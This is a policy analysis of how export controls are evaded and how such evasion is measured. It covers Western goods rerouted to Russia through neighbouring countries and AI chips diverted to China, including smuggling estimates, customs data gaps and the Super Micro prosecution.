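Every shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' statistics, as an export in one and an import in the other. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics. They seldom match exactly, because the importer's figure includes freight and insurance and because customs offices watch imports more closely to collect duty on them. A small, steady gap is normal, so economists look for a sudden change in the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports.

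From 2017 to 2021, the ratio of recorded imports to reported exports was close to one for a typical European product sent to Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. It fell sharply in 2022. For one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had recorded between 89 and 110 per cent of what the EU and UK reported sending, but in 2022 they recorded 30 per cent. For certain engine parts, the ratio fell from 95 per cent to 17 per cent. In both 2022 and 2023, more than 2 billion dollars of reported exports to the three countries, across all goods, did not appear in their import records.

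Chupilkin and colleagues conclude that many of these goods never left Russia. A lorry driving from Germany to Kyrgyzstan could lawfully cross Russia, and it faced few checks on leaving because Russia and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union. The driver could unload in Russia and save the cost of hauling the goods to Central Asia and back. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that 50 to 60 per cent of the abnormal exports to the three countries disappeared in this way.

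Bad record-keeping could produce the same gap, but the pattern makes that unlikely. After conversion from logarithms, the estimated fall in the ratio is about 46 per cent for the customs-union members and 7 per cent for other neutral neighbours, whose borders create a record of goods leaving the union. Trade with India, which has no land border with the union, showed no increase in missing goods. Lukaszuk's study of the 2014 sanctions also found that members of Russia's customs union sharply increased their trade with the sanctioning countries.

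Not all the missing goods were banned. The ratio fell by about 38 per cent even for products that no sanction covered. Many Western firms had left Russia by choice, and Russian customers may have used the same method to obtain lawful goods whose makers would no longer supply them. The ratio fell by an additional 16 per cent or so for dual-use goods and 27 per cent for industrial goods, and only these additional falls point to the export bans in particular.

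Traders could also evade sanctions by declaring goods as similar exempt ones, for instance industrial X-ray machines as dental equipment, but the study found no sign that this mattered much in aggregate. Traders apparently found it easier to falsify the destination than the description of the goods.

All of this trade was small beside what Russia lost. Comparing March to December of 2022 and 2023 with the same months of 2017–21, EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by 53.3 billion dollars, and exports of those goods to the three neighbours rose by 4.1 billion:

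4.1 ÷ 53.3 ≈ 0.08

The overall share is estimated at around 10 per cent or less. But for more than 450 product lines, the extra exports to the neighbours equalled over half of what Russia had lost, and for laptops they exceeded the whole loss. The average across thousands of products is therefore of little use to a government concerned with a particular one.

### Re-exports and substitute suppliers

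A customs office can mark goods as re-exports if they leave the country in much the same state as they entered, but a trader who wants to avoid attention can declare them as ordinary exports. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, looked for signs that military goods were reaching Russia through friendly countries. After the war began, those countries were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia. Some of the difference may reflect closer overall trade with Russia. The estimate also doesn't measure how much they exported.

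A University of Würzburg release suggests that political measures against evasion may have worked. It adds that the researchers still see an urgent need to close third-country loopholes and consider penalties for countries outside the sanctioning coalition one way to do so.

Using annual data from 2019 to 2024, Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found that the embargoes had sharply reduced direct trade. EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by 73 per cent relative to other trade, and exports of the high-priority items that Russia needs for weapons fell by 93 per cent. He also found that countries that imported more of a product from the EU exported slightly more of that same product to Russia. In most of his estimates, a 10 per cent rise in imports from the EU went with a rise of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in exports to Russia.

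Ito concludes that substitute suppliers mattered more than this "roundabout trade". For example, Türkiye's exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose to about four times their expected level, while EU exports of those goods to Türkiye showed no significant increase. If Türkiye had merely been passing on European goods, both should have risen.

This does not prove that Turkish factories made what Russia bought, because Türkiye could have re-exported goods that never passed through the EU, such as an American-branded component assembled in Asia. Ito acknowledges that product-level statistics cannot fully separate re-exports from local production. His method also relies on what the transit country records as imports, so it cannot detect goods unloaded in Russia on the way to Kazakhstan. And it leaves out Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, where EU and UK exports grew fastest.

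Trademark data help with the Turkish puzzle. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records of individual transactions, which list the seller and the trademark. It counts a sale as intermediated if a trader in a neutral country sold goods under a trademark from a sanctioning country, wherever the goods were made. By 2023 such sales had offset about a fifth of the fall in direct trade in industrial and dual-use goods. Russian buyers' switch to brands from neutral countries offset another 23 to 40 per cent. Almost a quarter of Russia's imports of sanctioned Western-branded goods involved combinations of product, trademark and exporting country that had not existed before the sanctions.

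Chinese suppliers gained the most from the shift in Russia's imports. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study for the French research institute CEPII, reports that China's share of Russia's imports of targeted products rose from 25 per cent in 2021 to more than 63 per cent in 2023. The study also calculates, product by product, whether extra imports from non-sanctioning countries made up for the lost supply. They did so in full for 37 per cent of sanctioned products and 33 per cent of unsanctioned ones, so the bans seem to have made little difference to how often replacement succeeded. But the figure was 73 per cent for strategic products, those on the EU's list of high-priority battlefield items.

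*Chinese Export Gains, EU Export Losses, and Russian Import Reorientation* (Sjöholm, 2026) finds that China's direct exports to Russia grew most in the products for which Russia had depended on the EU, but that in sanctioned goods they offset only part of the loss of EU exports. Trade through Hong Kong, Türkiye, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan replaced a substantial further share, though the two together still did not fully replace what the EU had sold.

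### Why the estimates differ

The highest estimate of evasion comes from *Evading Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026), which combined Russian transaction records with a detailed dataset of EU export bans. It estimates that at least 26 per cent of the EU's pre-war exports of sanctioned products continued to reach Russia through third countries. Most of the difference between this estimate and the 10 per cent in *Lost in transit* arises because the two studies count different things.

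Imagine that the EU sold Russia 100 machines a year before the war and now sells it 30. Another 7 arrive through the three customs-union neighbours and 19 through traders elsewhere. China sells Russia 50 more machines of its own. A researcher who looks only at the neighbours, and compares their trade with the fall in direct exports, gets:

7 ÷ 70 = 10 per cent

Counting every third country, and comparing the total with pre-war exports, gives:

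(7 + 19) ÷ 100 = 26 per cent

Someone who wants to know whether Russia replaced its lost supply has to include the Chinese machines:

(7 + 19 + 50) ÷ 70 ≈ 109 per cent

All three answers are correct, and only the first two measure evasion. The published figures vary along the same lines.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lost in transit* | Extra EU and UK exports to three neighbours, as a share of the fall in direct exports | About 10 per cent or less |
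| *Decision to leave* | Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods sold by neutral traders, as a share of the fall in direct trade | About 20 per cent |
| *Evading Sanctions* | EU sanctioned goods reaching Russia through third countries, as a share of pre-war exports | At least 26 per cent |
| Ito | Rise in a country's exports to Russia when its imports from the EU rise by 1 per cent | Mostly 0.02 to 0.03 per cent |
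| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Products for which other suppliers fully replaced the lost supply | 37 per cent of sanctioned and 73 per cent of strategic products |

Gaps in the records add to the differences between the studies. The transaction data behind *Decision to leave* do not properly cover trade inside the customs union, which *Lost in transit* examines, so the two studies capture largely different routes. Emlinger and Lefebvre had to leave out Kazakhstan and Belarus because declarations were missing. Russia also stopped reporting its imports from Kazakhstan after the war began. Researchers therefore know least about some of the countries best placed to help with evasion.

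Rerouting seems to have replaced a minority of the lost trade in dual-use goods from the EU, perhaps between a tenth and a third, and new suppliers seem to have replaced more. None of these methods detects smuggling that leaves no customs record, so the rerouted share could be higher.

### What the controls cost the buyer

Emlinger and Lefebvre report that Russia's import price index rose by 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022, after years of moderate growth. Prices of strategic products from non-sanctioning countries rose far more, by 122 per cent. Freight and insurance explain only a small part of the overall increase. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of it to suppliers who raised their margins once Western competitors had left.

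The replacements Russia bought may also have been of lower quality, since its prewar imports from the sanctioning countries cost 78 per cent more on average than the same kinds of product from elsewhere. The comparison uses only prices, so it cannot show whether the cheaper goods performed worse.

Evasion sometimes cost surprisingly little. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that re-exported Western products did not become more expensive than other goods from the same countries. In *Lost in transit*, the price of EU exports to the three neighbours rose by only about 3 per cent, but prices on the next leg, from those neighbours to Russia, roughly doubled. The mark-up seems to have gone to whoever sold the goods into Russia.

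*Evading Sanctions* combines these costs in a model of world trade. The bans raised the effective cost of trade from the EU to Russia by about 27 per cent on average, far less than full enforcement would have done. Evasion reduced Russia's loss of real income by 22 per cent, leaving 78 per cent of the full effect. If traders had faced no cost beyond the longer journey, only 45 per cent would have remained. The difference comes from other obstacles that the sanctioning countries put in the way, and it is a good argument for enforcing a control even when some goods get around it.

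### Transit bans, banks and secondary sanctions

In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it extended the restriction to industrial goods. The gap between sanctioned and other exports to the three neighbours began to narrow in March. It narrowed for every kind of sanctioned good, though somewhat more for dual-use goods, and the share of dual-use goods lost in transit also fell relative to other products. The restrictions are described as "partially effective" in Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov's slides for *Lost in transit, and other ways of working around trade sanctions*. These changes are hard to attribute to the transit rule alone, because the threat of penalties against intermediaries was also growing.

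A wider transit ban would also hurt honest importers, because Armenia and Kyrgyzstan are landlocked and few land routes between Europe and Asia avoid both Russia and Iran. Their governments also have little reason to help, because handling the extra goods brought in income. In 2022, extra exports from advanced economies to the two countries were equivalent to 8 to 11 per cent of their annual output.

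Enforcement of the same EU sanctions also varied between member states. The economist Robin Brooks, in *The Madness of EU Transshipments to Russia*, complains that four years after the invasion, goods from Germany and Italy were still reaching Russia through third countries, although Poland and the Baltic states had stopped this. The bans on direct sales have held much better. Veridica's *Sanctions, Shadow Trade and the Limits of Decoupling EU from Russia* cites Eurostat figures showing that EU machinery exports to Russia fell from 19.5 billion euros in 2021 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and vehicle exports from 8.9 billion to 153 million.

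Banks appear to have made a larger difference than border officials. In some trades, sellers usually ask for a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay and a bank in the seller's country confirms the promise. Both banks must run know-your-customer checks, and regulators have imposed large fines on banks that broke sanctions. Chupilkin and colleagues found that extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours came to about 21 per cent for products that normally rely heavily on letters of credit and 55 per cent for the rest.

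This evidence is indirect. It includes no observed case of a bank refusing a customer, and products that need letters of credit may differ in other ways that make them harder to reroute. Other research also points to payments as a weak spot. Jiao estimates that after the first Russian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, EU exports to Russia fell by 24.0 per cent and American exports by 53.1 per cent, on top of the effect of export controls. Chinese exports fell by 4.59 per cent.

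Secondary sanctions also exploit third countries' dependence on the dollar. They penalise a foreign company or bank for dealing with a sanctioned party, even where its own law allows the deal. According to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025), European firms left Iran under this threat, although the EU still supported the nuclear agreement, because they could not risk losing access to the dollar. The EU set up an alternative payment system, INSTEX, but it failed.

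In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled certain Russian business. Within two months, payments between Türkiye and Russia had slowed or broken down, according to seven sources cited in *Turkish-Russian trade cools amid fresh US sanctions threat* (2024), a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah. Turkish exports to Russia in the first half of 2024 were 28.3 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*.

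That figure covers lawful goods as well as banned ones. The American order also complicated payments for Russian oil, though it did not explicitly target energy. A bank that earns a small fee on each transfer and risks losing its dollar business will refuse doubtful customers before investigating them. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found the same caution among exporters. Trade with Russia fell many months before sanctions applied to it, and it also fell in goods that governments might have sanctioned but never did. They estimate that the threat of escalation reduced Russia's imports over 2022 and 2023 by about a month and a half's worth, or about 6 per cent of the two-year total.

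Pressure on some routes also shifted trade to others. B4Ukraine, a campaign coalition, argues that closer scrutiny of Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the former Soviet states made China and Hong Kong more attractive, because a few million dollars of extra exports attract less notice in economies that large. In the model in *Evading Sanctions*, closing five transit hubs would cut Russia's imports by another 10 percentage points. No government has tried closing all five at once, and some would be much harder to pressure than Kyrgyzstan.

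The November 2026 chip rule relies on a similar threat, that foreign data centres will lose access to future American chips. Turkey's experience suggests that such a threat can change behaviour quickly, but it also supports the worry that operators will turn away lawful customers.

### From bearings to AI access

None of these datasets shows who owned the buyer. A product-level trade record contains a product code, two countries and a value, so a Kyrgyz importer owned by a local family looks the same as one owned by a Russian arms supplier. Even the Russian transaction records, which name the seller and the recipient, do not show who controls either of them or whether a trader is newly registered in a third country. Trade statistics can therefore test controls based on destination, but not those based on headquarters or ownership.

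Mirror statistics also cover only goods, so they can include AI servers that pass through Malaysia but not the remote use of servers that stay there. The nearest equivalent for remote use would be to compare the chips an operator has installed with the computing time it bills to named end users. A large unexplained remainder would be as suspicious as vehicle parts that never reached Armenia. But only the operator holds both sets of figures, and a dishonest one could adjust them to match.

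Companies could probably reroute access to AI faster than these trade findings suggest. Traders in bulky goods needed two to four months to arrange lorries, warehouses and customs papers for new routes, while a company that rents computing power through a reseller needs only a contract and a way to pay.

Russia replaced many European products because Chinese factories already made something similar. Far fewer companies can supply the most advanced AI chips or a frontier model, so a buyer who loses access has fewer lawful alternatives. Controlling them could therefore deny buyers more than the bans on bearings did, but it also gives buyers a stronger motive to pay an intermediary. Russian buyers kept purchasing strategic goods after prices had more than doubled.

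The banking result is the most useful for designing KYC checks on access to computing and models. Rerouting was lower where someone other than the seller had to examine the customer and could be fined for getting it wrong. Ordinary payments for cloud services do not usually involve a letter of credit, so the cloud company or model provider would have to do much of that examination itself, even though it earns money from the customer.

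Companies' voluntary withdrawals had mixed results. *Decision to leave* compared Western brands that announced they were leaving Russia with brands that stayed or delayed a decision. Imports fell further for the brands that left, and their prices in Russia rose more, but neutral intermediaries also handled a larger share of the remaining imports. An AI provider that closes its service to a whole country can similarly expect fewer users there, with a larger share of them using somebody else's account.

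## How many AI chips have been diverted

No customs office records which AI chips are smuggled, so estimates of how many have reached China rely on indictments, press investigations and sellers' accounts of their own business. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

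An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power. Analysts calculate a chip's value in this unit by dividing its 8-bit speed by that of an H100. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, counts as about 0.3, and a B200 as about 2.5. The unit ignores memory, which matters a lot for some uses. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says it is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model.

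### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI first listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors or journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that it knew had failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases supply nearly nine-tenths of that: an alleged diversion of 2.5 billion dollars of Supermicro servers (141,000) and a shortfall at Megaspeed (111,000). Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites:

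136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

Missing chips may be in warehouses outside China, so the model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in hardware arrived, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it there.

The model then reduces the total by about a fifth for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that has come to light, for which the median assumption is about 25 per cent. A rough version with the middle of each range looks like this:

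| Step | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.50 | 56,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Sum | 192,000 |
| After the cut for inaccurate allegations: × 0.80 | 154,000 |
| After allowing for undetected smuggling: ÷ 0.25 | 614,000 |

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. The median for this half of the estimate was about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

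The estimate depends most on the detection rate. In the rough version, a rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million and a rate of 80 per cent only 192,000. Epoch AI chose its rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent respectively. It expects investigators to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The report also gives the upper end of its range as 80 per cent in the text but 60 per cent in a note.

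Dividing by a detection rate also treats undetected smuggling as proportional to the known cases. If investigators tend to catch the largest schemes, they may miss mostly small traders, and multiplying the Supermicro case by four would then overstate the total.

### Counting the sellers

The second half of the estimate starts inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal. Sellers advertise, and reporters can find and count them. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 were active in 2024, and that a typical one sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints, on a scale of multiples, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

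75 × 1,560 = 117,000

117,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The second line adds chips that buyers import themselves, assuming that 82 per cent pass through sellers a reporter could find. The range for the number of sellers is wider for 2025 because fewer articles gave a count. The model also allows for some very large sellers between April and July of that year, after the United States restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported more than 1 billion dollars of smuggled chips in those months, so restricting the H20 seems to have increased the smuggling of more powerful chips.

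This half gives a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the random draws from the two halves, with more weight on the diversion side. Averaging narrows the range, and the final lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either half.

That is harder to justify because the two halves are not independent. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion model alone gives a fair chance that the total is lower than that.

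The known deals also give some idea of how much more buyers pay because of the controls. One seller charged 103 million dollars for servers worth about 50 million at the manufacturer's price, roughly double, and another charged 230 million for servers worth 180 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites press reports from 2024 suggesting that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought lawfully in the United States and arrived within weeks.

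### How the estimates grew

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist's best guess was that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. They also simulated two ways a concerted smuggling effort might work, with results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. They estimated a 50 per cent chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

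By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had raised their median estimate for 2024 to about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On that estimate, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling by then, and Grunewald and Fist had searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several brokers may well have been advertising the same servers.

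ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, ran a similar simulation for 2025. The Supermicro indictment, once public, raised the median estimate by 30 per cent, from 240,000 H100 equivalents to 312,000.

| Year | Source | Median, chips | Median, H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range, H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
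| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Epoch AI compiled these figures, and its own are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers dealt in newer chips. The choice of unit causes some confusion. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which looks much lower than 660,000 but is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips. ChinaTalk's cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents counts every chip in the CNAS figure for 2024 as an H100. CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, so on its assumptions the total is nearly 40,000 too high.

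The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and the seller half of Epoch AI's model uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales.

### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on guessing a detection rate. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compared the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, and Malaysia recorded 0.6 billion dollars of exports:

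3.8 − 0.6 = 3.2 billion dollars

European countries recorded exports to Kyrgyzstan that Kyrgyzstan did not record as imports. In the present case the discrepancy is reversed, with the importer's figure more than six times the exporter's.

Some ordinary causes are too small to matter. Freight and insurance, even at 10 per cent of Malaysia's figure, would add only 0.06 billion dollars. Servers that leave in December and arrive in January should make little difference over two years.

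A more serious possibility is that the gap comes from the rules for recording countries in trade statistics. Import statistics usually record the country where goods were made, while export statistics usually record the destination the exporter knows about. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a trader in Hong Kong who sends them on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes servers in large numbers. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Comparing Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong with Hong Kong's re-exports to China would show how much of the gap this explains.

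Not every server contains a restricted chip. Many have no AI chips, and others may contain Nvidia's H20, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy until April 2025.

False declarations would produce the same pattern, and Malaysian officials have found some. At Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second shipment, described as electric components. A falsely described server would be missing from Malaysia's server export figures. Buying the chips breaks no Chinese law, so the Chinese importer has less reason to lie, and the same server could appear correctly in China's figures.

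Both seizures came after the period Juniewicz studied, and the reports describe the destination only as somewhere in Asia. The seizures show how the gap could have arisen, but her phrase "consistent with" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 130,000 H100 equivalents at $25,000 each, or 180,000 at the lower price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case. That is between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Adding it to that median could count some machines twice, because the list of known cases may already include them. Megaspeed's missing chips, for instance, had gone to Malaysia.

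The gap is also small compared with Malaysia's purchases. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Companies were building data centres there and buying ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of this equipment may well have stayed in Malaysia.

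### Contracts and shipments

In *Covert Compute*, published in September 2026, C4ADS counted only chips that it could find in documents and did no modelling. Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 showed universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for 1.7 million dollars. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth 13.4 million dollars, passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

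The two sums total 0.6 per cent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS considers its total too low, and another reason to think so is that private companies, which probably buy far more AI chips than universities, have no general duty to publish their purchases. The method is better at showing how the chips travel than how many there are. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same investigation, explains that the chips are often bought as part of large orders for many products, and that regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handle the sale.

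Some of the chips in these contracts may have entered China legally. For example, CAICT, a state institute, bought four A100s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers lawfully acquired nearly 198,000 A100s before the United States restricted them in October 2022, and a reseller could have supplied CAICT from those. The contract shows that CAICT obtained restricted chips, but not when they entered China. The shipment records include the date of the border crossing.

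### Smuggled chips, lawful purchases and rented computing

Epoch AI describes its median as roughly a third of China's total computing power. It puts the documented cases, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, at about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or made itself, which implies a lawful total of around 1.2 million:

660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 per cent

At the lower limit of 290,000 the share falls to about 19 per cent, and at the upper limit of 1.6 million it rises to 57 per cent. These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes them in its own estimate:

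| Source of computing power | Median, H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

These figures support the argument that smuggling matters less than offshore rental, which was largely lawful until November 2026. By ChinaTalk's medians, Chinese companies rent more than twice as much computing power abroad as smugglers have brought in. If Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling is right, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and the ranges overlap so much that smuggling could be the larger of the two. Smuggled computing power also roughly matches everything China has lawfully imported, so it is hard to call smuggling minor. Grunewald (2026), in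 *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The rental figure is the least reliable in the table. ChinaTalk estimated it from the possible size of known projects, such as a cluster in Johor that Oracle built for ByteDance, then multiplied the result to account for unreported projects. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. The US government also lacked information. While such rental was still lawful, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese firms reach Nvidia hardware overseas, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

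ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems to overstate the problem. During training, the heaviest data traffic is between chips in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing can start and monitor a run in Johor without much trouble. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

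Lawful sales could soon change the proportions. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. The obstacle was the Chinese government, which had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports.

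Even with all these routes, China has a modest share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up there, including chips China made itself. Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably, but without them China would probably have bought far more chips.

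### Intermediary countries and unknown owners

Every diversion case on Epoch AI's list involved middlemen, and Malaysia appears in all the main kinds of evidence. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and the 2026 seizures suggest that its customs officers now enforce the rule. The October shipment was worth less than 0.5% of the $3.2 billion gap, so the seizures are weak evidence of how much still gets through.

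CNAS proposed a way to measure the loss directly. BIS would keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample of them. Suppose that a million controlled chips are outside the United States and 10,000 have gone to China. A chip chosen at random then has a 99 per cent chance of being where its owner says it is, and the chance that 229 in a row all pass is:

0.99²²⁹ ≈ 0.10

If 229 inspections found nothing missing, BIS could be 90 per cent confident that smugglers had taken fewer than 10,000 chips. CNAS estimated that repeating this every six months for a stock of 10 million chips would take about 5,000 inspections a year and cost under 12 million dollars. The inspections would provide a measured detection rate to use in place of the assumed one.

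Inspections would still not show who controls the company that holds the chips. The smuggling totals don't show this either, because they include only chips that physically moved into China. If a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company buys H100s without the licence that the headquarters test requires and runs them in Johor, it breaks the rule, but Epoch AI's estimate does not include those chips.

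Company names in customs data sometimes help trace diverted chips. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used data that identify the parties to follow a trail from a firm called Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. But buyers can hide such links by using an unrelated name. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance company that wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each. A broker had it set up a Malaysian shell company that concealed any link to its parent, so customs records of the sale would show a Malaysian buyer.

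Knowing who owns a chip does not identify who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who owns the world's AI chips, does not track their use, because most frontier developers train and run their models on chips that belong to someone else.

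## Court cases on shell buyers and false end users

American prosecutions give the closest view of how sellers check their customers and where those checks fail. Much of what prosecutors have published is still allegation, since an indictment or criminal complaint states what they intend to prove. A guilty plea settles the facts only for the person who enters it.

### Super Micro and the replica servers

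In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people over servers made by Super Micro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. It then allegedly had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, including at least $510 million worth, a fifth of the total, in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

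As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held back shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

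EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. In December, the Commerce Department sent its own inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas for that visit by loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

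All these checks relied on evidence the suspects could supply themselves, such as a lease or a sticker. Checking who owned the buyer might not have helped, because the alleged lie was about where the servers would go, and a company with entirely local owners could have told the same lie.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and the court is due to sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes the government's account more credible but proves nothing against Liaw, who denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says the three deceived it too. Its independent directors have opened an investigation with outside lawyers and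 forensic accountants, according to Fortune (2026).

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds a defendant, Sam Shao. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), some of the diversion was carried out on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI's list of known cases treats Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so it may count some chips twice.

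### A dormant company in Texas

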